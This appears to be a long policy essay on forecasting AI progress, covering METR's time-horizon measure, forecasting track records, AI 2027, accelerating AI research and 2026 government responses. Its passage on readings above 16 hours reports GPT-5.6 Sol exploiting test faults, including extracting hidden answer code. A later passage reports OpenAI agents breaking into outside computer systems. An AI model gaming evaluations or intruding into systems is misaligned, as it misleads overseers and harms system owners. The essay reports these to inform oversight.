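People outside the AI companies mostly forecast by extending public test results, above all METR's time horizon. In The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University calls METR's evaluations "hugely influential" well beyond Silicon Valley, and investors study METR's chart for signs that the boom is fading or speeding up. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and others at METR introduced the measure and found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Less than a year later, METR's data supported three very different growth rates.

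### One series and three growth rates

METR calculates the 50 per cent time horizon by fitting a curve that shows how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, then finding the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. The result measures task difficulty, not how long an AI system can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

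In January 2026, METR (2026) published results from an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The time horizon doubled every 196 days for models released since 2019, every 131 days for those released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024. The table projects each rate forward from Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released in November 2025 with an estimated time horizon of 320 minutes.

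| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time horizon in November 2026 | Time horizon in November 2027 | Date when it reaches a month of full-time work (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours | 70 hours | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 37 hours | 255 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 93 hours | 1,600 hours | February 2027 |

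After two years, the highest projection is 23 times the lowest. A fit that starts in 2019 averages slow early progress with faster recent progress. A fit that starts in 2024 follows the recent pace more closely but relies on fewer models. Forecasters who pick the starting year after seeing the data can therefore largely determine the result.

The selection of tasks also affects the trend. With METR's earlier set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set overlaps heavily with the old one, but it lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent. These changes made the trend steeper. METR considers the new set better and thinks its tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

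*How to game the METR plot* argues that the steady exponential trend comes partly from the method. METR's curve uses a logarithmic scale for task length, so a model that solves one more long task tends to raise the time horizon by a percentage instead of a fixed number of minutes. METR also concentrates on models likely to set a record. This is a fair warning against reading too much into a smooth line, but the doubling time depends on how soon the next record-setting model arrives, which the method does not determine. METR also found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve with a finite-time singularity. It did not adopt an S-curve because it saw no slowdown, and without one, tiny differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

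A forecaster therefore has to decide whether the recent pace will last. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), an essay on the January figures, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, partly because reinforcement learning will by then take up a sizeable share of the companies' spending on computing. A company can increase that share much faster than its total budget while the share is small, but not once it is large. Forecasters of solar power and population would have benefited from this kind of argument about what drives growth. But the self-improvement loop could counteract this slowdown by providing a new source of rapid progress just as the current one runs out.

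### Readings above 16 hours

METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take people 16 hours or more. METR is also less certain how long people need for the longer tasks. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, it had timed people on only five by January and estimated the times for the rest.

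Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, which is 11 months of progress at the fastest rate in the table and two years at the slowest, so a single measurement could not show which rate was right. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that nobody could tell whether progress had really sped up or the acceleration was a statistical artefact.

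Cheating made the next time-horizon estimate even less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated the time horizon at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated such attempts. METR trusted neither number but still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

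On 20 November 2026, METR published an updated assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the old set, and others have no single right answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs clearly useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A minister who wanted to know whether AI could soon choose its own research directions would learn more from these weak results than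 from another doubling on the coding tasks.

### Forecasts that were too low

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest to forecast the best scores AI would reach on four tests by June 2022.

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, problems from mathematics competitions | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, examination questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
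| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to mislead the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters did not expect MATH scores to pass 50 per cent until 2025. They had almost no past results to extrapolate from, because the test was new and the best score so far was 6.9 per cent. At the end of June 2022, just before the contest closed, Google announced that Minerva, a model trained on large amounts of mathematical and scientific text, had passed 50 per cent. The forecasters failed to foresee a jump, which is different from exponential growth bias, where people misjudge an existing growth curve.

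The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, held a much larger tournament in the summer and autumn of 2022. It included experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Superforecasters gave the scores that AI later reached a probability of 9 per cent on MATH, 7 per cent on MMLU and 20 per cent on QuALITY, a reading test. Experts gave them 21, 25 and 44 per cent. Both groups did worst on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance by then, and their median date was 2035. Experts had given it an 8.6 per cent chance, and their median date was 2030.

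These four misses all resulted from the same advances in language models, so they are not independent. But participants in the same tournament expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, which is evidence against a general tendency to underestimate technology.

Tests also became obsolete sooner than their designers intended. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, says that AI matched people on many new benchmarks much faster than expected, which made it hard to create a lasting one. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, explain why their international safety report for policymakers needed an early update. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, had risen from about 5 to 25 per cent since the start of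 2025. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a score of 74.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic reported that score itself, and the model could use tools, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

A test's scoring scale affects whether forecasts are too low or too high. When the best score is 7 per cent, a forecast can be far too low but hardly too high. Near the top of the scale, scores have little room to exceed forecasts, and progress often slows on the last and hardest questions. A record of forecasts that covers mostly new tests will therefore make forecasters look more pessimistic than one that covers mostly old tests.

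The most recent low forecasts were about how much AI would speed up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and estimated in November 2026 that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to the TheZvi blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

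METR's estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, so its lower end meets the top of Greenblatt's forecast. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR compared test scores for successive models, including three that Anthropic had not released, and its estimate covers only abilities that are easy to measure. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI doing research and rules out extra computing power as the main cause, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for that share. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up. Until the evidence is public, it is safer to say that progress at Anthropic has sped up than to say how much of this is due to AI.

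### Forecasts that were too high

The best-known forecast of a rapid self-improvement loop is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* finds that most of what the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, predicted in 2021 for the following five years came true. Some of it happened early, such as AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025, but a predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda did not happen.

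AI 2027 was a scenario, but it was much closer to a forecast than the scenarios produced by the UK's epidemic modellers. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when the team began writing. They wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and accepted that each added detail made it less likely to come true exactly.

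The detail made the scenario unusually easy to check. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the authors compared it with events:

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date when the leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
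| Length of coding tasks AI can do with 80% reliability | Rapid growth | 1.04 times the predicted pace by one version of the forecast, 0.66 times by another |
| How much AI speeds up software research | A clear rise during 2025 | By the end of 2025, about where the authors had first thought it stood at the start |

They concluded that progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. The figure depends on the method of averaging. In the first grading, the mean across individual predictions was already 75 per cent and the median was 84 per cent, but nearly half of those predictions concerned computing power, which they thought should count for less. There are two results for coding tasks because the graph they originally published contained an error. Progress nearly matched a corrected version of their model, but the published curve was steeper.

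If AI progress continued at 65 per cent of the pace AI 2027 predicted, the events it placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75 per cent, they would happen between about the middle of 2027 and the end of 2028. The authors expected these events later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow. Progress that is a third slower than forecast can therefore delay events by only a year or two. If the rest of the scenario were right, a government that ignored AI 2027 because it was running late would have little extra time.

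Assessments of a forecast can also change quickly. AI 2027 predicted that AI would speed up software research 1.9 times by the end of 2026, and early that year its authors judged this measure well behind schedule. METR's November estimate for Anthropic is close to 1.9. METR's figure covers progress from all causes, so the two are not exactly comparable, but the prediction no longer looks clearly too high. According to a reply on Second Thoughts, a blog that had discussed the assessment, revenue was by then even further ahead of the scenario.

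Other predictions were wrong. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work that people can do. *2025 in AI predictions* collects more recent examples. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, which the collection rates as mostly false. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have general AI by the end of 2025. Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 2025. None did, but in 2026 OpenAI reported an AI-generated proof for the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. If the proof is correct, McLau's date was off by less than a year, though he was wrong about which model would solve it.

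On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median forecast date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026, while benchmark scores kept rising. Part of the reason is the question's definition, which requires a single system to hold a conversation like a human, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. The date depends on whichever condition AI meets last. A company could make its models far better at coding without bringing that date any closer, so the median is a poor measure of how fast AI is speeding up its own development.

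### Extending the line

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, published the essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He compared reactions to AI with the early weeks of COVID-19, when many people dismissed the idea of a pandemic even though the growth in cases already pointed to one. He wrote that people see AI make programming mistakes and conclude that it will never do the job, although a few years earlier it could not program at all. He added that others notice little difference between two successive chatbots and decide that progress has stopped.

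Schrittwieser based his forecasts on METR's time horizon and on GDPval, an OpenAI test in which professionals from 44 occupations compare AI's work with that of human experts. He predicted that models would work autonomously for eight hours by mid-2026 and that at least one would match experts in many industries by the end of that year. He thought that extending straight lines on a graph would give better forecasts than most experts do. His employer sells such models, but his predictions were clear enough for others to check.

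The first forecast came true early by METR's usual standard, a 50 per cent success rate, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. But few employers would say that someone can work alone for a day if the work fails half the time. The forecast failed by the stricter standard of an 80 per cent success rate. Naam puts the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model tested in the spring, at only three hours by that standard.

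The prediction about matching experts looks doubtful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. One research organisation is a small sample of workplaces, but the models were the newest available in November.

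The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, has argued that the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine, and that succeeding half the time is far from reliable. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. A computer can score all of METR's tasks, hardly any include a penalty for mistakes, and none require dealing with other people. METR concedes much of this. It compares an eight-hour task in its set to what a new employee unfamiliar with the project could do in eight hours, and reports that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it.

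These objections show that the time horizon overstates what AI can do at work today, but not that the growth rate is wrong. If the real tasks AI can handle were always one thirty-third as long as the benchmark tasks it can handle, its progress on real work would lag by about five doublings, which is 15 months at METR's fastest rate and 2.7 years at its slowest. To refute Schrittwieser's argument, critics have to show that this lag is growing.

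In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from the companies' own data that AI completes research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80 per cent reliability. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the figure at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmarks implied.

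OpenAI reported faster progress on longer tasks. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks its agents completed without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March. The length of task they could complete 23 per cent of the time had therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend.

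Both results can be true if AI's ability to complete long tasks some of the time is improving faster than its ability to complete short tasks reliably. When an agent fails one 15-minute task in five, the length of the task is rarely the reason. The instructions may be unclear or a tool may break, and Naam tried to adjust for such causes. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code that runs finished models, so a change in the mix of tasks could explain part of the rise. Still, the data support Marcus and Naam on reliability better than they support the claim that progress on real work has stalled.

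### Bias or caution?

Low forecasts of AI progress look like exponential growth bias, but a forecaster can also do the arithmetic correctly and predict less progress because they doubt the trend will last. Such doubts can be right, as they would have been about world population growth in 1960. Readers can't tell from the forecast alone whether the forecaster misjudged exponential growth or doubted that it would continue.

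A survey of forecasts for 2025 gives mixed evidence. Respondents expected a top score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best model reached 81 per cent. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, forecasting only about half the actual figure. Revenue has no ceiling and had been compounding, so exponential growth bias could explain this underestimate. But respondents may also have doubted that the companies would find so many customers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* suggests that overshooting on the benchmarks is not a reason for forecasters as a whole to change their views much.

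The forecasters' confidence is more revealing. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. People who think a trend may slow should still leave a fair chance that it will continue, so such a low figure is hard to defend as caution. It may reflect a poor understanding of the technology more than poor arithmetic.

People can also forecast slow progress toward general AI because they distrust the benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that people may agree on next year's benchmark scores but disagree about how much those scores matter. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize, which expects general AI later. In that case, neither side is misjudging exponential growth, so explaining compounding to them would not change their forecasts.

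*My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptical reply to AI 2027, predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. METR's estimate for Anthropic already puts this in doubt, unless "meaningfully" requires much more than a doubled pace.

Forecasting tournaments could distinguish bias from caution by asking forecasters two questions about each trend. The first is what level the quantity will reach if growth continues at the present rate. This has a correct answer, so an answer that is too low is an error. The second is how likely growth is to continue at that rate. Judging those answers requires many trends. If a forecaster gives each of many trends an even chance of slowing, about half of them should slow.

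An experiment could test the same thing more directly by giving half the forecasters a growth rate and the other half the same rate as a doubling time, with the value after each doubling written out. Both groups would have the same evidence about whether the trend will last. If the second group gave higher forecasts, faulty arithmetic would explain at least part of the difference. If the forecasts matched and were still low, doubts about the trend would be the likelier reason. A minister should then ask the forecasters what they expect to stop the trend.

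## How governments and companies responded to faster AI progress in 2026

Governments and companies had to decide what to do before forecasters settled whether AI progress had sped up. In the June 2026 essay that reported how much of its code Claude writes, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option of slowing AI development. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly half worked at Anthropic and almost a quarter withheld their names.

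During the summer, AI agents from OpenAI broke into outside computer systems, and other companies reported similar incidents. These incidents made the subject harder for politicians to put off. On 12 September Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Companies have a harder time coordinating their pace on their own, partly because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law.

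Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September and agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI and to set up a channel for serious AI incidents. The next round of talks is due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence", and the White House said that Xi had agreed to use it (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Their use of the term therefore doesn't mean that either government thinks superintelligent machines exist.

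On 28 September Chan and colleagues published their paper on an intelligence explosion. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the 22 authors, briefed members of Congress. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the teams that run the controls. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no law enforces it.

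In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton's job includes developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. In November the Justice Department started its own task force. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says it will protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters.

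Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As of early December, the companies in the White House accord were to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and they wanted the committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to a Czech news report (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026).

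Hardly any of these measures deal directly with the self-improvement loop. AI research could speed up greatly without causing an incident, so neither the US nor China would have a reason to use their new channel for AI incidents. The two governments had also not settled when the channel would open, which incidents would count or what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report from September. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

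Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, so a model may already have helped build its successor by the time it is tested.

### Why the window for action might close

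Chan and colleagues write that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." One reason is that laws, institutions and physical defences take years to build, and AI may speed up threats more than protection. For example, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

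People could also lose the knowledge they need to intervene. As they do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and less expertise to fix them. A flawed AI system might pass its flaws on to the next one. If a government then ordered a company to correct its systems, the company might not have anyone left who understood them well enough to do so.

The third reason is that companies, states and branches of government can restrain one another only as long as none of them can vastly outthink the rest. A company or government with a large lead in AI could use targeted persuasion on the officials who might restrain it, or turn a modest military advantage into a decisive one. Rivals might threaten or attack it before it could do either.

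Only the first of these reasons requires AI progress to accelerate sharply. Even at today's pace of progress, people could lose expertise if AI keeps taking over more of the research. Governments therefore have a reason to monitor the automation of AI research even if the returns to research turn out to be too low for an intelligence explosion.

Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. They say that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. Their estimate that AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028 assumes that METR's fastest growth rate continues, though the same data support two others. They also describe ways society could get more time. AI might become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it did at everything else, or new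 inventions might have to wait for experiments and factories. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that Chan and colleagues consider an explosion far from certain.

Governments can justify preparing without certainty about how AI will progress, but some measures need stronger evidence than others. Chan and colleagues propose reporting duties, emergency plans and war games, which are fairly cheap and would be useful even if AI progress slowed. They also propose limits on how fast capabilities may grow, and ways to pause particular research in data centres. These limits and pauses could delay new medicines, or let a government favour one company by holding back the rest. The paper does not specify how much evidence governments should require before activating each measure.

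### Ten doublings for one law

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, began in August 2026. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, the time horizon (the length of task an AI system can handle) would double almost ten times between those dates. It would grow about 900-fold, for example from one minute to 15 hours.

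Some of the time the EU spent on the AI Act was useful. The 2021 proposal classified AI by use, with the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules during the negotiations, and ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the subject urgent. If the EU had passed the law within a year, it would probably not have covered general-purpose models, the technology that now matters most.

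The EU postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The first delay, 16 months, is long enough for four doublings at the recent pace of one every four months. But the EU passed the amendment in only about eight months, so it can act faster than it did on the original law, though it may be easier to agree on lifting a burden than on imposing one.

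The table shows how much a quantity would grow while governments put different measures in place.

| Measure | Time taken | Growth if it doubles every 196 days | Growth if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 63 months | about 900 times | nearly 60,000 times |
| EU amendment postponing the high-risk duties, from proposal to law | 8 months | 2.4 times | 4 times |
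| White House accord, from signing to the planned committee meeting | 4 months | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| UK Coronavirus Act 2020, from introduction to law | 6 days | 1.02 times | 1.03 times |

The British government introduced its emergency law quickly partly because officials had already drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic. The White House accord was agreed quickly because it has no legal force. Governments can also act fast under powers they already hold. For example, the US government tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology only days before the Shenzhen summit, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

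The AI Act allows some quick changes. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can change that threshold without a new law, although the European Parliament and the member states have three months to object and can extend this by another three. But the threshold is based on computing power, while the self-improvement loop may work mostly through better software. If software efficiency triples every year, a model trained just below the threshold in two years will be as capable as one trained with nine times as much computing today. Frequent updates would help only if the Commission also took better software into account.

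### Deciding before the evidence is in

David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He gives the example of a British royal commission in the early years of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars raised from untarred roads.

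Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to reverse when they prove wrong, and technologies that remain easy to change. He did not think better forecasts would solve the problem.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, describes an "evidence dilemma" that policymakers face with AI. Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared for a sudden jump in capabilities.

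CSET doubts that one assumption of Collingridge's dilemma, that waiting brings knowledge, holds for automated AI research. Experts who expect progress to accelerate and those who expect it to level off make different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not settle their dispute. Suppose that AI's share of research tasks rises from 26 to 60 per cent while the pace of progress barely changes. One expert could conclude that the remaining human work is the only thing preventing explosive progress, and another that AI has taken over the tasks that mattered least. A government that waited for them to agree would lose time without learning much.

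Cheap precautions can be justified with much less evidence than expensive ones. If a precaution costs €1 million and would prevent a loss of €50 million, it is worth taking when the chance of that loss is above 2 per cent. If waiting raises its cost to €10 million, the chance has to be above 20 per cent. Researchers seem to make a similar distinction. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found almost all in favour of more transparency, but divided over regulatory "red lines". A government can drop a reporting requirement fairly easily if it proves pointless, and in the meantime the reports provide evidence for harder decisions.

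### A century of change in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask readers to imagine that all the changes of the past hundred years had happened in ten, while people still thought and made decisions at their usual speed. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months. Scientists would have tested an atomic bomb about eight months after discovering nuclear fission. The 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would have shrunk to 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who advised his brother during the crisis, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have chosen a much riskier course.

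The danger comes from progress speeding up while human thinking does not. If people had also thought ten times as fast, nothing important would have changed. Ord applies this to AI companies, whose systems may improve faster than the companies can deliberate about them and faster than society can understand and respond. If progress were ten times as fast, voters electing a president for four years would be choosing one for what used to be 40 years of progress.

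The comparison probably exaggerates how fast daily life would change. New drugs need trials, new machines need factories, and many products need a regulator's approval. If those steps took as long as they usually do, slow institutions would hold back much of the change. But AI companies generally don't need anyone's approval to use a new model in their own research, so institutions would slow the spread of inventions much more than they slowed AI's self-improvement.

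MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that governments cannot always leave hard decisions to more capable AI, because some challenges arrive before that AI exists and some opportunities disappear early. For instance, rules about who may control the most powerful AI are much easier to agree on while nobody knows who will have it.

### Reasons not to slow down

Early rules can focus on the wrong danger, as Collingridge's royal commission did. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) thought AI policy was already making this mistake. The voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies that year covered only models more powerful than any then available. Companies made no new commitments about the products they were already selling, despite problems such as unreliable answers and threats to jobs. O'Shaughnessy also warned that requiring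 a licence to train advanced models would favour large companies over small ones, and that treating AI as a security matter would shut civil rights groups and poorer countries out of the discussion.

Some of his technical doubts now look weaker. He expected the rising cost of computing to be hard to sustain, but OpenAI's spending on it kept growing almost fourfold a year until 2025. But his warning about misdirected rules does not depend on those doubts. A government with few technical staff must choose whether they spend the next year preparing for an intelligence explosion or investigating harm AI is doing now.

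He also distrusted the people giving the warnings. In 2023 Altman proposed to Congress a licensing scheme that would not have applied to the models his company was selling. In 2026 many of the people who asked for tools to slow AI down still worked for the companies developing it. A slowdown could protect those companies' lead over competitors, and warnings of extreme danger also advertised how powerful their products were.

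They do not all have the same interests, though. Chan and colleagues want inspectors and compulsory reporting inside the leading companies, which would cost those companies money and reduce their secrecy. More than half of the authors are academics or work for non-profits, and the company scientists signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). The Decoder reports on a separate statement about AI's economic effects whose signatories include Daron Acemoglu, an economist who had predicted they would be modest.

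Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who long expected gradual progress, said in September that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He was joining OpenAI's non-profit safety team, so he was not really an outsider. In interviews, Field and colleagues found academics more sceptical about an intelligence explosion than researchers at AI companies. Company researchers may exaggerate because of their jobs, or they may have seen evidence that academics have not, and the interviews cannot show which.

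A leader can also understand all of this and still refuse to slow down. Suppose a president thinks the current race has a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If only the president's country slowed down, that chance would fall to 4 per cent, because a rival would carry on. But the chance that the rival gained a decisive lead would rise from 20 to 35 per cent. On these invented numbers, slowing down makes sense only if the president considers a catastrophe more than 15 times as bad as the rival's lead. Delayed cures and lost economic growth would also count against slowing down.

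Trump told the Shenzhen meeting that AI is almost entirely positive but has some negative aspects that call for great care, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. That view doesn't depend on a low estimate of how fast AI is improving, so his opposition to a slowdown is poor evidence that he misjudges the pace. A president who believed in an intelligence explosion might be even keener to reach one first, because of the military advantage.

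If each country could verify that the other had also slowed down, the risk of catastrophe might fall further, and neither country would fall behind. This is the best argument for the request in "Pacing the Frontier", because a government that opposes a slowdown today can still want the means to verify one. Verification will not be easy to arrange. In VOA's report, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

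### Triggers, inspectors and AI for officials

Stock exchanges already use triggers agreed in advance. If the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7 per cent in a day, American exchanges normally stop trading for 15 minutes. They stop again at 13 per cent, and at 20 per cent they close for the day. Exchanges stopped trading under this rule on four days in March 2020, without having to debate whether to do so during the crash.

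No measure of AI progress is as public and undisputed as a share index. Chan and colleagues concede in a note that they have no precise definition of an intelligence explosion, so a law could not simply require action when one begins. If the law instead required action once a company's AI was improving twice as fast as a year earlier, a regulator and the company could still disagree about whether it had crossed that line. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was about twice as fast, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also needed 11 weeks to make the estimate, which would be far too slow in an intelligence explosion.

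Governments could set several triggers and require stronger evidence for stricter measures. A company might have to report more once the whole range was above 1, meaning that some acceleration was almost certain, and pause its most automated research only once the whole range was above 2. Anthropic's result would have met the first condition but not the second. Companies might still find ways to keep the measured number low. A later government could also repeal the rule, but it would have to do so openly.

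Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the wait for such estimates. Chan and colleagues compare them to the inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants and the examiners the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal banking regulator, sends into banks. Being on site does not guarantee that evaluators will learn of problems or act on them. Bank examiners were working inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when it lost about $6 billion on trades by its London office. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information from them and that they had failed to follow up on warning signs.

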